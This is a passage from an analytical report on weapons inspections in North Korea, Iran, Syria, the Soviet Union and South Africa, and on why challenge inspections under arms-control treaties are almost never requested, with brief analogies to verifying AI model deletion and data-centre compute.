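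Intelligence also became less reliable. In Sellström's view, Western agencies lost their objectivity because their governments wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and they kept giving inspectors stories of violations. Democracy Now! reported that before the war American leaders cited Kamel as a source on Iraq's weapons, although he had told the UN that Iraq had destroyed them.

Governments that distrusted the inspectors could still discount inspections that found nothing. Suppose a government was 90 per cent sure in late 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons. If it thought inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding any that existed, several months without a find should have cut its confidence to 47 per cent. If it put that chance at only 50 per cent, it should still have been 82 per cent sure. Governments had good reason to choose the lower figure after the discoveries of 1995, which showed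 that Iraq had deceived inspectors who could already go anywhere.

A state that secretly deleted a forbidden AI model could put itself in the same position. Inspectors might find an empty disk, but they could not confirm to other governments that the model was gone unless they had witnessed the deletion and had a reliable record of earlier copies.

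## North Korea, Iran, Syria, the Soviet Union and South Africa

Unlike Iraq, which opened its buildings because it had lost a war, North Korea, Iran, Syria, the Soviet Union and South Africa were undefeated when inspectors first arrived, and each kept more control over what the inspectors saw. Their records are therefore a better guide to how inspections work in a country that has not been defeated. The five cases differ in how much access the host allowed, what first revealed a problem, what inspectors added, and what followed a refusal.

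### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), North Korea's first report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed a small reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Officials also showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and said they had extracted it all in a single operation in 1990.

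North Korea at first invited Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA before he led UNMOVIC, to tour its nuclear sites, and it let inspectors take samples of its plutonium and of the waste left over from making it. The samples contradicted its declaration. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match", because the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared and the plutonium pointed to waste that it had not shown.

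Analysts can also estimate when somebody separated a batch of plutonium. One form of the element, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. Leaving aside the much slower decay of the americium itself, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after t years is

2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium from a single operation should all be the same age, but the agency's analyses indicated several operations. The analyses could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams, which would be an embarrassment, or kilograms, which might be enough for a bomb.

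To find out, inspectors needed the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix told the Council that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Six kilograms, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, would fit in a lunch box but leave 1,200 cubic metres of waste.

American satellite images suggested where the waste might be. In September 1992 two IAEA officials had visited a building near the reprocessing plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment there. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Other images showed workers covering a second site with earth that autumn, removing the road to it and planting trees.

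Blix first asked for an informal visit under an earlier North Korean invitation, because he thought North Korea would accept this more easily than a special inspection. The minister he asked neither agreed nor refused. Ten weeks later, on 9 February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of both places, its first such demand for an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both were military sites unrelated to nuclear work. The Board of Governors looked at the satellite pictures in a closed session and backed the demand on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

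The Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but kept restricting inspections of its declared sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that North Korea offered that August to admit a team only to change the tapes and batteries in surveillance equipment. The team completed only part of its work.

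The refusal also put other evidence at risk. Analysis of the fuel in the small reactor could have shown how long each rod had been inside, and so whether North Korea had removed an earlier load and extracted its plutonium. The IAEA proposed a way of unloading the rods that would preserve this evidence. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded them so hastily and haphazardly that the analysis became virtually impossible.

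The United States proposed sanctions, North Korea warned that they would mean war, and the two governments settled the crisis in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two new reactors worth about $4 billion. It did not have to open the suspected waste sites until much of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer estimated was at least five to seven years away. The deal collapsed in 2002, before North Korea was required to open the sites.

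Within months, inspectors had used material North Korea handed over to show that its declaration was false, but they never established how much plutonium was missing. Fischer concludes that the United States accepted this uncertainty about the past to stop further production, and the freeze held for eight years. But North Korea had faced few consequences for refusing access, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

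### Iran since 2002

Iran had admitted inspectors by invitation for a decade before its enrichment plant became public knowledge. In 1991 it offered to let the IAEA visit any location, and the agency made four such visits. The Washington Institute notes that the two sides agreed on the timing, sites and equipment beforehand. To avoid mistrust, the inspectors did not use GPS receivers, so they could not confirm that their hosts had taken them to the sites they had requested. Iran then cited the lack of findings as proof of compliance.

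In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly identified two undeclared sites in Iran, a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Western intelligence agencies may have known of them earlier. Building Natanz in secret was not necessarily a breach, because Iran's agreement at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors later found evidence of unreported work with uranium.

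When IAEA inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003, they found centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at an advanced stage of development. IAEA experts doubted that Iran could have got so far without testing the machines on uranium gas, but Iran denied having done so. Their suspicion centred on Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran did not let them take samples there until August, after it had extensively refurbished the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted the gas tests.

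Inspectors take these samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories then examine individual particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle with much more of it must have come from enriched material. But a swipe sample cannot show how much material there was or who made it. Inspectors found some highly enriched particles in Iran, and Iran blamed them on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 the agency compared them with particles on parts from Pakistan, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The swipes had exposed a false declaration, but they did not prove that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium.

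Iran had more success when it could strip a site before inspectors arrived. It demolished buildings and removed soil at Lavizan-Shian in Tehran before inspectors visited in 2004, and their samples showed no nuclear material. In early 2012, the agency asked to see a suspected explosives-testing building at the Parchin military base. Satellite images then showed demolition and earth-moving there, and the agency's head did not enter until September 2015. Samples contained a couple of processed uranium particles, too few to establish what had happened there. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister identified a warehouse in Turquzabad. Inspectors found uranium particles there the following February, but the containers that had stood there were gone.

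Inspectors did much better at the enrichment plants Iran had declared. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when Israel attacked in June 2025, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, even though Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. However, Iran removed surveillance equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) acknowledged that it could never reconstruct the missing record of centrifuge production.

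The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, over undeclared material and activities at several locations. Israel began bombing nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors. By November they had returned to many undamaged facilities, but Iran then cancelled the agreement they were working under. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped inspections again.

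In June 2026, after a preliminary agreement to end the war, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, announced that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Few have taken place since. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Board's November meeting that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The bombed sites remain closed, and nobody outside Iran can verify where the highly enriched uranium is. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's usual yardstick.

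Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but a declaration is of little use to inspectors if they don't know where the plant is. They were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

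Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has ruled out inspections of threatened or attacked facilities as long as the IAEA declines to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling. Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors, and its silence about the uranium is alarming. But a government that has been bombed twice also has an innocent reason to refuse, since a report confirming where the uranium survived would show its enemies where to strike. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a bomb programme than it would have been in peacetime.

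### Syria's reactor and its chemical weapons

Syria had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol when Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert, in September 2007. The IAEA did not receive the allegation that the building was an unfinished reactor until April 2008, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008). By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building.

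Syria admitted inspectors to the site once, on 23 June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium of a type not included in Syria's declared stocks. Syria attributed the particles to Israeli missiles. The agency also examined Syria's purchases of pumping equipment, graphite and barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said the purchases were for civilian use, but the IAEA (2010) judged that the goods could have supported a reactor and that Syria's explanation for the barite conflicted with other information.

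Syria refused a return visit and access to three other places that the agency suspected were connected to the reactor. Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, warned that the inquiry had reached a dead end and that Syria could stall it permanently by denying access. The agency never demanded a special inspection. In 2011 it concluded from the evidence it had that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and the Board found Syria in breach. Syria still kept the other sites closed for more than a decade.

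Syria restored inspectors' access in stages. In 2024 inspectors sampled three related locations and found processed uranium particles at one of them, according to Arms Control Today (2025). President Bashar al-Assad fell that December, and the new government promised the agency unrestricted access. In July 2026 the government reported a store of nuclear material, which inspectors visited in August.

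Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the agency confirmed Dair Alzour was a reactor under construction, which vindicated the 2011 assessment. The agency also confirmed that a connected location held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and that Syria had made the fuel itself. The Board closed the case on 9 September 2026, 19 years after the bombing.

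Inspectors had identified the reactor from fragments, but their one visit did not lead them to the fuel or the factory that made it. Intelligence services may have been closer. According to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), Israeli and American officials had been monitoring a facility known as "Site 99" for two years, and Israeli officials said it held material from the reactor project.

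Even a cooperative government could not restore all the evidence. Zappei and Colborne (2026) report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Grossi thought it "very possible" that Assad's officials had set off explosions to hinder an investigation. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, complained that gaps remained over North Korea's role and any plan to reprocess the fuel. Zappei (2026) reports in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* that Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspections director, sees no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggests that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea.

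Syria's chemical weapons case was different because Syria declared a large stockpile and handed it over. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Sellström writes that OPCW staff had found 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons by the end of October. Syria and other governments removed or destroyed all the known elements of the programme, mostly by mid-2014.

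Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. From 2014, an OPCW team compared it with documents, interviews and samples. The team found traces of nerve agents or their ingredients at places where Syria had declared none. Syria repeatedly amended its account, adding, among other things, a plant for making the poison ricin. By late 2024 the team had opened 26 issues and closed only seven. Syria generally let the team in but explained little, so inspectors could show that its account was wrong but could not establish the correct one or say how much remained. According to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026), the new government has been working with the OPCW since Assad's fall to dispose of what he left.

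### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but, as Sellström notes, has no organisation to verify compliance. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed such weapons alongside military laboratories.

In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, giving outsiders their first strong grounds to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials correctly suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory, but they could not visit the city, and some prominent American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The dispute went on for more than a decade. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described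 the scale of the programme.

The British and American governments raised his evidence privately with the Soviet government, which denied having an offensive programme but agreed to visits. In January 1991 a joint American and British team toured four Biopreparat institutes. These inspections were entirely consent-based. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy director who hosted the team, later recalled that his staff had cleaned up beforehand and planned long speeches and meals to use up the visitors' time.

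At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors still found chambers for testing how explosions spread germs through the air. One was dark, and a Soviet official tried to stop a British visitor from using his torch. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, a scientist told the British microbiologist David Kelly that the laboratory was working with the smallpox virus. More senior staff quickly denied this. The World Health Organization had authorised only two laboratories to keep the virus, in Moscow and Atlanta.

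The team left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but it had not found a weapon or a stock of germs intended for one, and the hosts had a defensive or medical explanation for almost everything. The convention had no inspectorate to which the two governments could take their suspicions, and Moscow could veto any action by the Security Council. The two governments also wanted to protect Mikhail Gorbachev, with whom they were negotiating the end of the Cold War. They kept the findings quiet, and the Soviet work continued.

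In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme, and Alibek moved to the United States, where he described it in detail. That September the three governments agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with military sites to follow once they had settled the rules. Visits took place in 1993 and 1994, including Russian visits to American and British drug companies. The process then stalled over the military laboratories, which Western inspectors have never entered. The US government still judges that Russia has an offensive programme.

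Kelly and his colleagues had a harder task than the inspectors in North Korea, who could compare a measured quantity with a declared one. Bacteria can grow from a tiny sample, so an accurate inventory on the day of a visit reveals little about what a laboratory produced last month or could produce next week. Data centre inspectors would have the same difficulty unless the host had to account for some quantity, such as the hours each chip had run.

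### South Africa

Of these five countries, only South Africa wanted inspectors to discover everything about its nuclear material. It had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and engineers dismantled the weapons before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

Others had found signs of the programme long before. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and South Africa abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure. But neither superpower could see how many bombs South Africa later made.

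IAEA inspectors began checking South Africa's declared nuclear material in late 1991. The government offered access to any location, declared or not, but at first it did not admit that some of the uranium had come from bombs. De Klerk disclosed this to Parliament in March 1993, and the agency then added weapons specialists to the team.

Their main task was to establish that no bomb-grade uranium was missing. An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so

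uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the leftovers

If the uranium-235 fed into a plant exceeds the total in its product and leftovers, the host may have kept some product back, but measurement error can hide or mimic such a gap. If a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 711 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly all of the 100 tonnes ends up as leftovers. An error of 0.02 percentage points in measuring the leftovers' uranium-235 content therefore changes the balance by about 20 kilograms, close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

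Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first found a discrepancy in South Africa's nuclear material balance. They resolved it by working through years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant and questioning the people who had run it. They also examined surviving weapon components, visited former weapons buildings, and watched South Africa make the test shafts at the Kalahari site unusable. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme survived.

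That conclusion is a judgement, and a bomb's worth of hidden uranium could have fallen within the margin of error. South Africa had also destroyed its weapon designs before inspectors saw them. Governments still accepted the result, partly because South Africa had kept the uranium from the bombs and the records of producing it. Iraq had little comparable evidence for the weapons it destroyed in secret. South Africa also had a plausible motive for honesty, since it wanted to end its isolation and de Klerk's government was about to give up power.

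### Where detection began

The table lists the earliest publicly known source for each discovery. Governments protect their informants, so secret intelligence may have come first in more of these cases than the record shows.

| Hidden activity | First source of detection | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea: undeclared plutonium, 1992 | IAEA analysis of declared plutonium and waste | Evidence of several reprocessing operations, but no total |
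| North Korea: suspected waste sites, 1992 | American satellite images | Little; North Korea refused the special inspection |
| Iran: Natanz and Arak, 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Confirmation of what the sites were |
| Iran: centrifuge tests at Kalaye Electric, 2003 | IAEA technical assessment, then swipe samples | Evidence that led Iran to admit the tests |
| Iran: Turquzabad, 2018 | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles, after the containers had gone |
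| Syria: reactor, 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles and a judgement of "very likely" |
| Syria: uranium store, 2026 | The new government's disclosure; foreign intelligence was already watching a suspected store | Measurement of about 73 tonnes |
| Syria: gaps in the chemical declaration, from 2014 | OPCW comparison of documents, interviews and samples | Proof that the account was incomplete |
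| Soviet Union: biological programme | The Sverdlovsk outbreak, then a defector | Strong suspicion, but no weapon |
| South Africa: nuclear weapons programme | A Soviet satellite, 1977; the host disclosed the bombs in 1993 | Confidence that the programme had ended |

Readers cannot calculate a detection rate from this table. It omits undiscovered cheating, and its cases are well known because something went wrong or, in South Africa, unusually well. Several rows also come from the same country, so they are not independent.

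One pattern holds despite these objections. Inspectors exposed false accounts of things a host had let them examine, as with North Korea's plutonium and Syria's chemical declaration, but informers, satellites or the host itself usually revealed hidden sites. Iraq's history largely fits this pattern. If other states have undeclared sites that nobody has found, the pattern is stronger than the table suggests. Undiscovered forgeries at declared sites would weaken it, because inspectors would then be worse at checking accounts than their known successes imply.

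When a host resisted entry in these cases, inspectors either never got in or arrived after the host had time to alter the site. Uranium particles sometimes survived the delay, which is why Iran's refurbishment of Kalaye Electric failed to hide its work there. Syria's demolition of its reactor and North Korea's disorderly unloading of fuel hid more, because inspectors needed to establish quantities and histories as well as find traces.

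## Why challenge inspections are almost never requested

Since April 1997, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has been able to demand a challenge inspection of any other member. No government is publicly known to have done so. Tucker noted in 2002 that no one had requested one. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) found that there had still been no requests by the end of 2021, and none has come to light since. Members had not used the convention's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack either.

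IAEA special inspections are almost as rare. Acton and colleagues count two, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and no third has become public. North Korea refused. Romania asked for its own inspection, to build confidence that it had given up the nuclear weapons programme of its overthrown dictator, Nicolae Ceausescu. According to the Washington Institute, Romania made the request in May 1992, the agency looked into unreported experiments in separating plutonium, and its head reported the results in September. As far as the public record shows, no state has ever admitted IAEA inspectors for a special inspection that it did not want.

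### Accusations without a challenge

Governments have accused one another of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's article by Greengarden, reports that in 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Iran denied it, and the United States never requested an inspection. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at its naval base at Guantanamo Bay, but did not request one either. In January 2002 John Bolton, the US official responsible for arms control, said that a challenge inspection might sometimes be the best way to resolve such concerns, but his government still did not request one. He complained that some members treated any request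 as an abuse of political power.

Syria's refusal to let inspectors return to its bombed reactor gave the IAEA a strong case for a special inspection. Acton and colleagues argued that if Syria refused a legally binding demand, the Board of Governors could find it in breach without first proving what the building had been. The Board could then report the case to the Security Council for information only, and Council members could promise not to impose sanctions if Syria cooperated.

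The agency kept making ordinary requests. In November 2010 its chief inspector, Herman Nackaerts, told reporters that the special inspection had "become very difficult to use" and that he wanted to lower the threshold, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'* (2010). Diplomats expected the agency to avoid a confrontation with Syria, whose reactor had already been destroyed, while tension was rising with Iran, whose nuclear work was continuing.

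Syria had belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than four years when a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed about 43 people on 7 April 2018. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, including 76 at the Barzah research centre. Greengarden argues that if the three governments knew enough to bomb these sites, they knew enough to name them in a request for a challenge inspection.

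OPCW inspectors visited Barzah twice in 2017, under a decision of the OPCW's Executive Council, and found no violations of the convention. But Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January, postponed it on security grounds and did not admit the team until 25 February. Inspectors did not see every area. Even the slowest timetable for a challenge inspection, about five days, would have given Syria far less time to move things.

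After the Douma attack, the OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, a team created in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals in Syria. The team could not enter Douma until almost a week after it reached the country. It concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine, but its mandate did not let it identify them or search the places where the chlorine might have come from.

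Bertha describes a series of such improvised bodies, including the team that checked Syria's declaration. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations named those responsible for chemical attacks until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. A new team within the OPCW took over that task in 2018. The OPCW (2026) lists four reports in which this team held Syria's armed forces responsible for chemical attacks.

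In September 2013, governments also created a simpler alternative to the challenge inspection for Syria. Any member could name a suspected Syrian site, and the OPCW would inspect it unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or expected consultations to settle the matter. Bertha found no record that anyone had used this procedure. She cannot tell whether governments never named a site, the Director-General turned down requests, or members thought consultations were still under way.

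The Executive Council later ordered inspections itself. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that the Council adopted a decision against Syria in July 2020 by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. The decision called for inspections at two sites connected with attacks in 2017. Masterson's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* reports that Syria had not let the inspectors in by February 2021.

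### Visits at the victim's invitation

In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and accused Russia. It then asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which experts visit a state at its own request. Laboratories chosen by the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification and found the agent very pure.

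The experts worked in Britain, so they could not search for where the poison was made, which would have required a challenge inspection in Russia. Arms Control Law pointed out at the time that Britain would have needed "extraordinarily precise information" about where the agent was produced or stored. A small, recent batch might have come from almost any laboratory. When the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok in 2020, the OPCW again confirmed the substance, this time in support of a German investigation. Masterson notes that it never formally investigated Russia over either poisoning.

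Ukraine has used technical assistance visits since July 2024. The first followed months in which Ukraine and Russia had accused each other of using chemical weapons. *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations* (Rozei, 2024) reports that OPCW experts brought 70 gas and vapour detectors and taught Ukrainians how to use them.

The experts examined evidence on later visits. Ukraine gave them a grenade shell and two soil samples collected from a trench after an incident on 20 September 2024, according to Arms Control Today. Two months later, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories working separately had found CS, a tear gas, in the grenade and in the soil beside it. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. In a second report, the OPCW (2025) said CS had been found in more grenades, and in soil and vegetation where they had lain. After an incident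 near the village of Mariivka in February 2025, Ukraine asked the experts to collect samples and files, interview witnesses and have the samples analysed, according to a further OPCW report (2025).

None of these tasks included finding out who had thrown the grenades. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, OPCW staff told members after the second report that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from", only whether they were on the front line. Some delegations questioned the team's methods even for this limited work, and the Director-General replied to them in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024).

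Ukraine had to make the accusation against Russia itself. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a 79-page Ukrainian report that became public in November 2026. The OPCW thought Ukraine's handling of the evidence met the OPCW's standards, and 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy dismissed it, saying it rested on a fabricated social media post. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases in which Russia used chemical munitions, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026). By March 2026, Ukraine counted three OPCW visits that had dealt with its evidence (Ukraine, 2026).

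A challenge inspection would probably have added little in Ukraine. Russia may lawfully keep CS tear gas for its police, so finding it in a Russian depot would not prove a violation. The violation happens on the battlefield, where inspectors would have to reach the right Russian unit during the fighting.

| Occasion | What governments did instead | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| US accusations against Iran, from 2000 | Public accusation | Whether Iran had chemical weapons |
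| Cuba's accusation over Guantanamo Bay | Public accusation | Whether it had any basis |
| Syria's reactor, from 2008 | Ordinary IAEA requests for access | What the related sites held |
| Douma, 2018 | Air strikes and a fact-finding mission | What the bombed sites had contained |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Technical assistance visit to Britain | Where somebody had made the poison |
| Ukraine, since 2024 | Technical assistance visits and a national investigation | An independent finding on who used the tear gas |

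### How well the explanations fit

Governments rarely explain why they did not request a challenge inspection, so most of the proposed reasons come from analysts. Some of these reasons fit the cases much better than others.

A request for a challenge inspection has to include the information behind it, which could expose a spy or an intercepted telephone line. Greengarden notes that Tucker suspected this was why Washington never challenged Iran. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not explain the absence of a challenge to Syria. The United States had released its intelligence on the reactor in 2008. At Douma, residents' videos had spread widely on social media, and the air strikes revealed which sites the three governments suspected. After Salisbury, Britain may not have requested an inspection because it had no location to name.

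Fear of retaliation is also a plausible explanation for American restraint, since the United States has many secret military sites and poor relations with Iran and Cuba. Greengarden replies that several states could make a request together, so that no single one attracted the retaliation, and that the Executive Council would probably block a vengeful request as frivolous. The second reassurance is weak, because blocking a request takes 31 votes. The Council's 2020 decision against Syria received 29, which would not have been enough to block a Syrian request to inspect an American site. But a country can challenge others without having been challenged itself. Cuba could have demanded entry to Guantanamo Bay at any time, so American restraint towards Iran did not protect the United States from a Cuban request.

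Officials have openly worried about inspections that find nothing. Laura Holgate, who had worked on weapons of mass destruction in the Obama White House, warned that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, Russia would use the result to discredit the organization. She was talking about investigations of alleged attacks, but a challenge inspection carries the same risk. In the most suggestive case, Barzah, inspectors had already cleared the site twice. A third clean report, from an inspection that Washington had demanded, would have made the missile strikes much harder to defend. Whether anyone in Washington, London or Paris considered this is unknown.

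The political difficulty of asking is better documented. Bolton's speech shows that some members regarded a request as hostile in itself. Greengarden adds that China, Iran and Russia have maintained that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before requesting a challenge inspection. The European Union disagrees, with good reason, because the negotiators changed the text from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". A requesting state would still have to win that argument in public and under time pressure. The IAEA met similar resistance. According to an article it published, some governments insisted after the discoveries in Iraq that inspectors should check declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions", and many were uneasy about the use of foreign intelligence. Nackaerts's remark in 2010 suggests that asking was still very difficult politically almost two decades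 later.

Powerful allies' ability to block an inspection is a poor explanation for the lack of requests. Only three members of the OPCW Executive Council voted against the 2020 decision on Syria, and nine abstained. Even if all 12 had opposed a challenge inspection, they would have been 19 votes short of stopping it. Russia has since lost its place on the Council, and in November 2025 it failed to win a seat for the third year in a row (Kohanets, *Ukraine Elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026–2028 as Russia Loses Bid*). But Russia can still veto any penalty in the UN Security Council, as it vetoed the joint investigation in 2017. A government that expects no penalty to follow has less reason to request an inspection.

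The fear that a cheating state would empty the site before inspectors got in might deter governments from requesting a challenge inspection, but it cannot explain why they chose a fact-finding mission that took longer to reach Douma, or routine visits to Barzah that Syria could postpone for weeks. Greengarden overstates the advantage of a challenge inspection when he writes that monitoring the exits would stop Syria from moving weapons undetected, since the inspected state itself keeps the first exit records. A challenge inspection would still have been faster, but no government requested one.

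The explanation that states had easier alternatives fits Douma, Salisbury and Ukraine best. A fact-finding mission or technical assistance visit let governments obtain laboratory results without demanding entry to another state's military sites. In Salisbury and Ukraine, the state that felt wronged was also the host, so it could give inspectors immediate access to the relevant places. However, these visits answered a narrower question, and none gave inspectors access to the accused state's own buildings. Washington had no comparable alternative for Iran because no attack had left samples to analyse, and it went no further than accusing Iran publicly.

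The long disuse of challenge inspections has probably become a reason not to request one. Tucker warned in 2002 that a badly executed first inspection could damage the convention and would set a precedent for other treaties. Bertha thinks expectations have risen every year, which makes it harder for any government to go first. Acton and colleagues blame the IAEA's hesitation on the crisis that followed North Korea's refusal. But disuse cannot explain why no government requested an inspection in the convention's first few years. The political consequences of a request and the fear of exposing sources or inviting retaliation are more likely reasons for that period.

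No single explanation covers all six occasions. The best-documented explanations are political repercussions and easier alternatives, which together explain most of the record since 2008. Secrecy and retaliation remain plausible explanations for Iran, but the evidence for them is mostly inference. In Ukraine and perhaps Salisbury, governments may have correctly judged that a challenge inspection was the wrong tool.

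### Can an unused right still deter?

Defenders of challenge inspections can reply that the absence of requests could even be a sign of success, because a state thinking of hiding nerve agent must allow for inspectors turning up. Bertha accepts that the existence of the right to request an inspection may deter violations, but expects the effect to fade.

A potential cheat can get some idea of the risk from the record. If governments had had a 10 per cent chance of making at least one request each year, the probability of 29 years without any would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 5 per cent. The yearly chance was therefore probably below 10 per cent, if it stayed roughly constant, and this is the chance of a request against anyone at all. How governments behave once they suspect a cheat matters more to that cheat. Iran and Syria are the most relevant examples, and neither faced a challenge.

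Syria is also the clearest case in which the right to request a challenge inspection failed to deter. Masterson suggests that the lack of any precedent may have led the Assad government to think it could keep and use chemical weapons at little risk. She offers no evidence of what Syrian officials believed, but later discoveries are consistent with her view. In January 2026, with the new government's help, OPCW staff visited a military base that held undeclared items. The OPCW (2026) had warned before the visit that some of them might count as chemical weapons. While Assad was in power, any member of the convention that knew about the base could have demanded access to it.

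The OPCW finished overseeing the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles in 2023, according to SIPRI. Members may have complied because they feared being caught with hidden stocks, but it could also be that most of them had no further use for the weapons, or that routine inspections were enough to keep them honest.

The most direct evidence for distinguishing between these possibilities would be documents or testimony from inside a secret programme. Officials who took the threat of a challenge inspection seriously would have discussed it, and might have kept stocks small or abandoned a site because of it. Syrian archives and former officials may now show whether anyone in Damascus took the threat seriously.

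The physical layout of a hidden programme can also indicate whether the government feared a challenge inspection. A government that did would want to be able to clear a building within the five days or so that the rules allow. Large, fixed stores that would take weeks to move suggest that the government was not worried about inspectors, although they could also mean that it trusted the site's secrecy. If several other governments corrected their declarations in the months after the first real challenge inspection, it would probably mean that they had been discounting the risk until then.

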